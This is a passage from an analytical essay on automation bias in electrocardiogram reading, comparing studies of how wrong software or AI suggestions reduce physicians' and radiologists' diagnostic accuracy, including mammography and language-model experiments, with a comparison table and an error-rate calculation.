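The records of 159,630 ECGs in Los Angeles are much less informative about errors because nobody established a reference diagnosis. Even where a physician changed the computer's diagnosis, the computer may have been correct.

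Chiu and colleagues suggest that experienced physicians examine the statements more critically, since those with under 15 years of experience changed the fewest. But eight of the 104 physicians read about half of the ECGs (80,000). One or two of these eight with unusual habits could shift the figure for a whole experience group, which may be why the rate of changes rises and then falls with experience. The researchers also excluded physicians who changed over 95% of their reports, so the rate for all the hospital's physicians was somewhat higher than the published 31.3%.

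The same records suggest that physicians may have missed some of the software's omissions. Physicians removed ischaemia-related terms from reports 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. The software may often report ischaemia that isn't there and seldom miss it. Physicians could also have produced this pattern by checking only the terms the software printed, since noticing a missing term requires reading the tracing itself. An independent panel could distinguish these explanations by reading a random sample of the electrocardiograms whose final reports don't mention ischaemia.

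### Comparing ECGs with mammograms

Experiments with other kinds of decision support provide another check on the size of the fall in accuracy. Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias and combined results from some of them. They found that wrong advice increased the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% in relative terms. In the 2003 trial, the share of incorrect answers rose from 43.3% to 51.7%, a relative increase of 19%, and the estimates from Brno give about 14%. These figures are reasonably close, but they are not independent, because the combined studies included ECG experiments.

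The results of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) seem far worse. The 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of suspicion for breast cancer. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category only 19.8% of the time.

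This result looks extreme beside a fall of 8 points, but the Brno experiment gives similar numbers when one compares wrong advice with correct advice there too:

| Readers | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Mammography, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Mammography, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
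| Brno, non-cardiology fellows | 86.4% | 27.4% | 59.0 |
| Brno, cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% | 43.2 |
| 2003 trial, residents | 68.1% | 48.3% | 19.8 |

The Brno fellows' results are much closer to the radiologists' than to the 2003 residents'. Much of the apparent contrast between ECGs and mammograms therefore comes from comparing two different measures. One is the loss of accuracy when readers go from no advice to wrong advice. The other is the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong advice, which also includes the gain from correct advice.

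A real difference may still remain. If the fall for inexperienced radiologists were only 8 points, as in the ECG estimates, they would have got just 28% of the mammograms right on their own, which seems low for doctors choosing among a handful of categories. *Augmentation or erosion* also describes an eye-tracking experiment with an unaided condition. Reading alone, ten breast-screening readers in England's health service found a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI program had missed, but only 39% when they had its output. This 32-point fall is four times the ECG estimates, but it comes from a small group of readers and a set of images with an unusually high number of AI errors.

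A difference as large as the fall in accuracy in mammography doesn't require a run of correct advice beforehand. In Brno, half of the single statements were wrong, and accuracy differed about as much between correct and wrong advice. Trust-building could still help explain the mammography result, since readers who have just seen ten good suggestions have reason to accept the eleventh, while many clinicians already distrust ECG software. The AI label may not matter much either, as Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice reduced clinicians' accuracy whether it supposedly came from an AI system or from a person.

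The answer format explains more of the differences in the table. A radiologist gives each mammogram one category, and the Brno fellows gave each tracing one overall diagnosis, so copying a wrong suggestion always makes the answer wrong. The 2003 residents could get credit for a true finding even when they agreed with an error, so their accuracy was bound to be less sensitive to wrong statements.

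How easily readers can check the advice may matter too. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias mostly in tasks with high "verification complexity", where checking the advice takes a lot of mental effort. To check "atrial fibrillation", a reader can look for P waves and an irregular rhythm. A BI-RADS category sums up several features of an image, so checking it requires much the same judgement as choosing it. When an AI program has missed a cancer, the reader has to search the whole image again. This would explain a larger fall in mammography. But Lyell and Coiera note that few studies tested their results for significance against a control condition, so the evidence for the general pattern is limited.

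ECG statements also vary in how easy they are to check, so an experimenter could test whether checking effort matters without using mammograms. The experimenter would time one group of readers as they checked each wrong statement, then have a different group read the same tracings with and without those statements. If effort does matter, accuracy should fall more for the statements that took longer to check.

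### Newer software

No ECG experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted wrong statements and attributed them to a deep-learning program or a language model. Cabitza and colleagues came closest in 2022, when they gave readers advice from a simulated AI system, some of it wrong. The evidence from planted errors therefore predates the software hospitals are now beginning to use.

Recent ECG studies address related questions. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, compared emergency physicians with a deep-learning program and two language models on 36 ECGs. The comparison can show which is more accurate, but not what a physician does after seeing a program's mistake. The 2025 experiment with marked tracings used only correct diagnoses, and the MyoECG results don't separate readings made with correct outputs from those made with wrong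 ones.

Experiments outside electrocardiography suggest that newer systems can also mislead doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians who could consult error-free advice from a language model scored 84.9% on six written cases, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. If the 11.6-point difference came entirely from those three cases, scores on them fell by an average of about 23 points. Like the Brno drops, this figure compares wrong advice with correct advice, so the fall could be smaller when compared with no advice.

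An experiment with an unaided baseline gives a figure closer to the ECG estimates. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians diagnosed 73% of conditions correctly on their own and 61.7% with a systematically biased AI model, a fall of 11.3 points. The baseline came from only two cases per clinician, always read first, so differences between cases could explain part of the fall.

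Newer programs can explain their answers, whereas an ordinary ECG machine prints a line or two. In a study of 257 medical students making 3,855 diagnostic decisions, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that adding explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy among 111 students, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having no explanation. Students may be easier to persuade than doctors, but both results suggest that a wrong ECG diagnosis could do more damage if the program gave convincing reasons for it.

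More accurate software would produce fewer wrong statements, but readers might trust it more and find each wrong statement harder to reject. Suppose a program's error rate drops from 10% to 5%, while the fall in reader accuracy caused by a wrong statement doubles from 8 to 16 percentage points. Wrong statements would then lead to 0.8 fewer correct answers per 100 tracings with either version. A hospital that replaces its ECG software therefore can't assume that halving the errors will halve the harm. Applying the old 8-point fall to the new error rate would underestimate the loss as 0.4 correct answers per 100 tracings.
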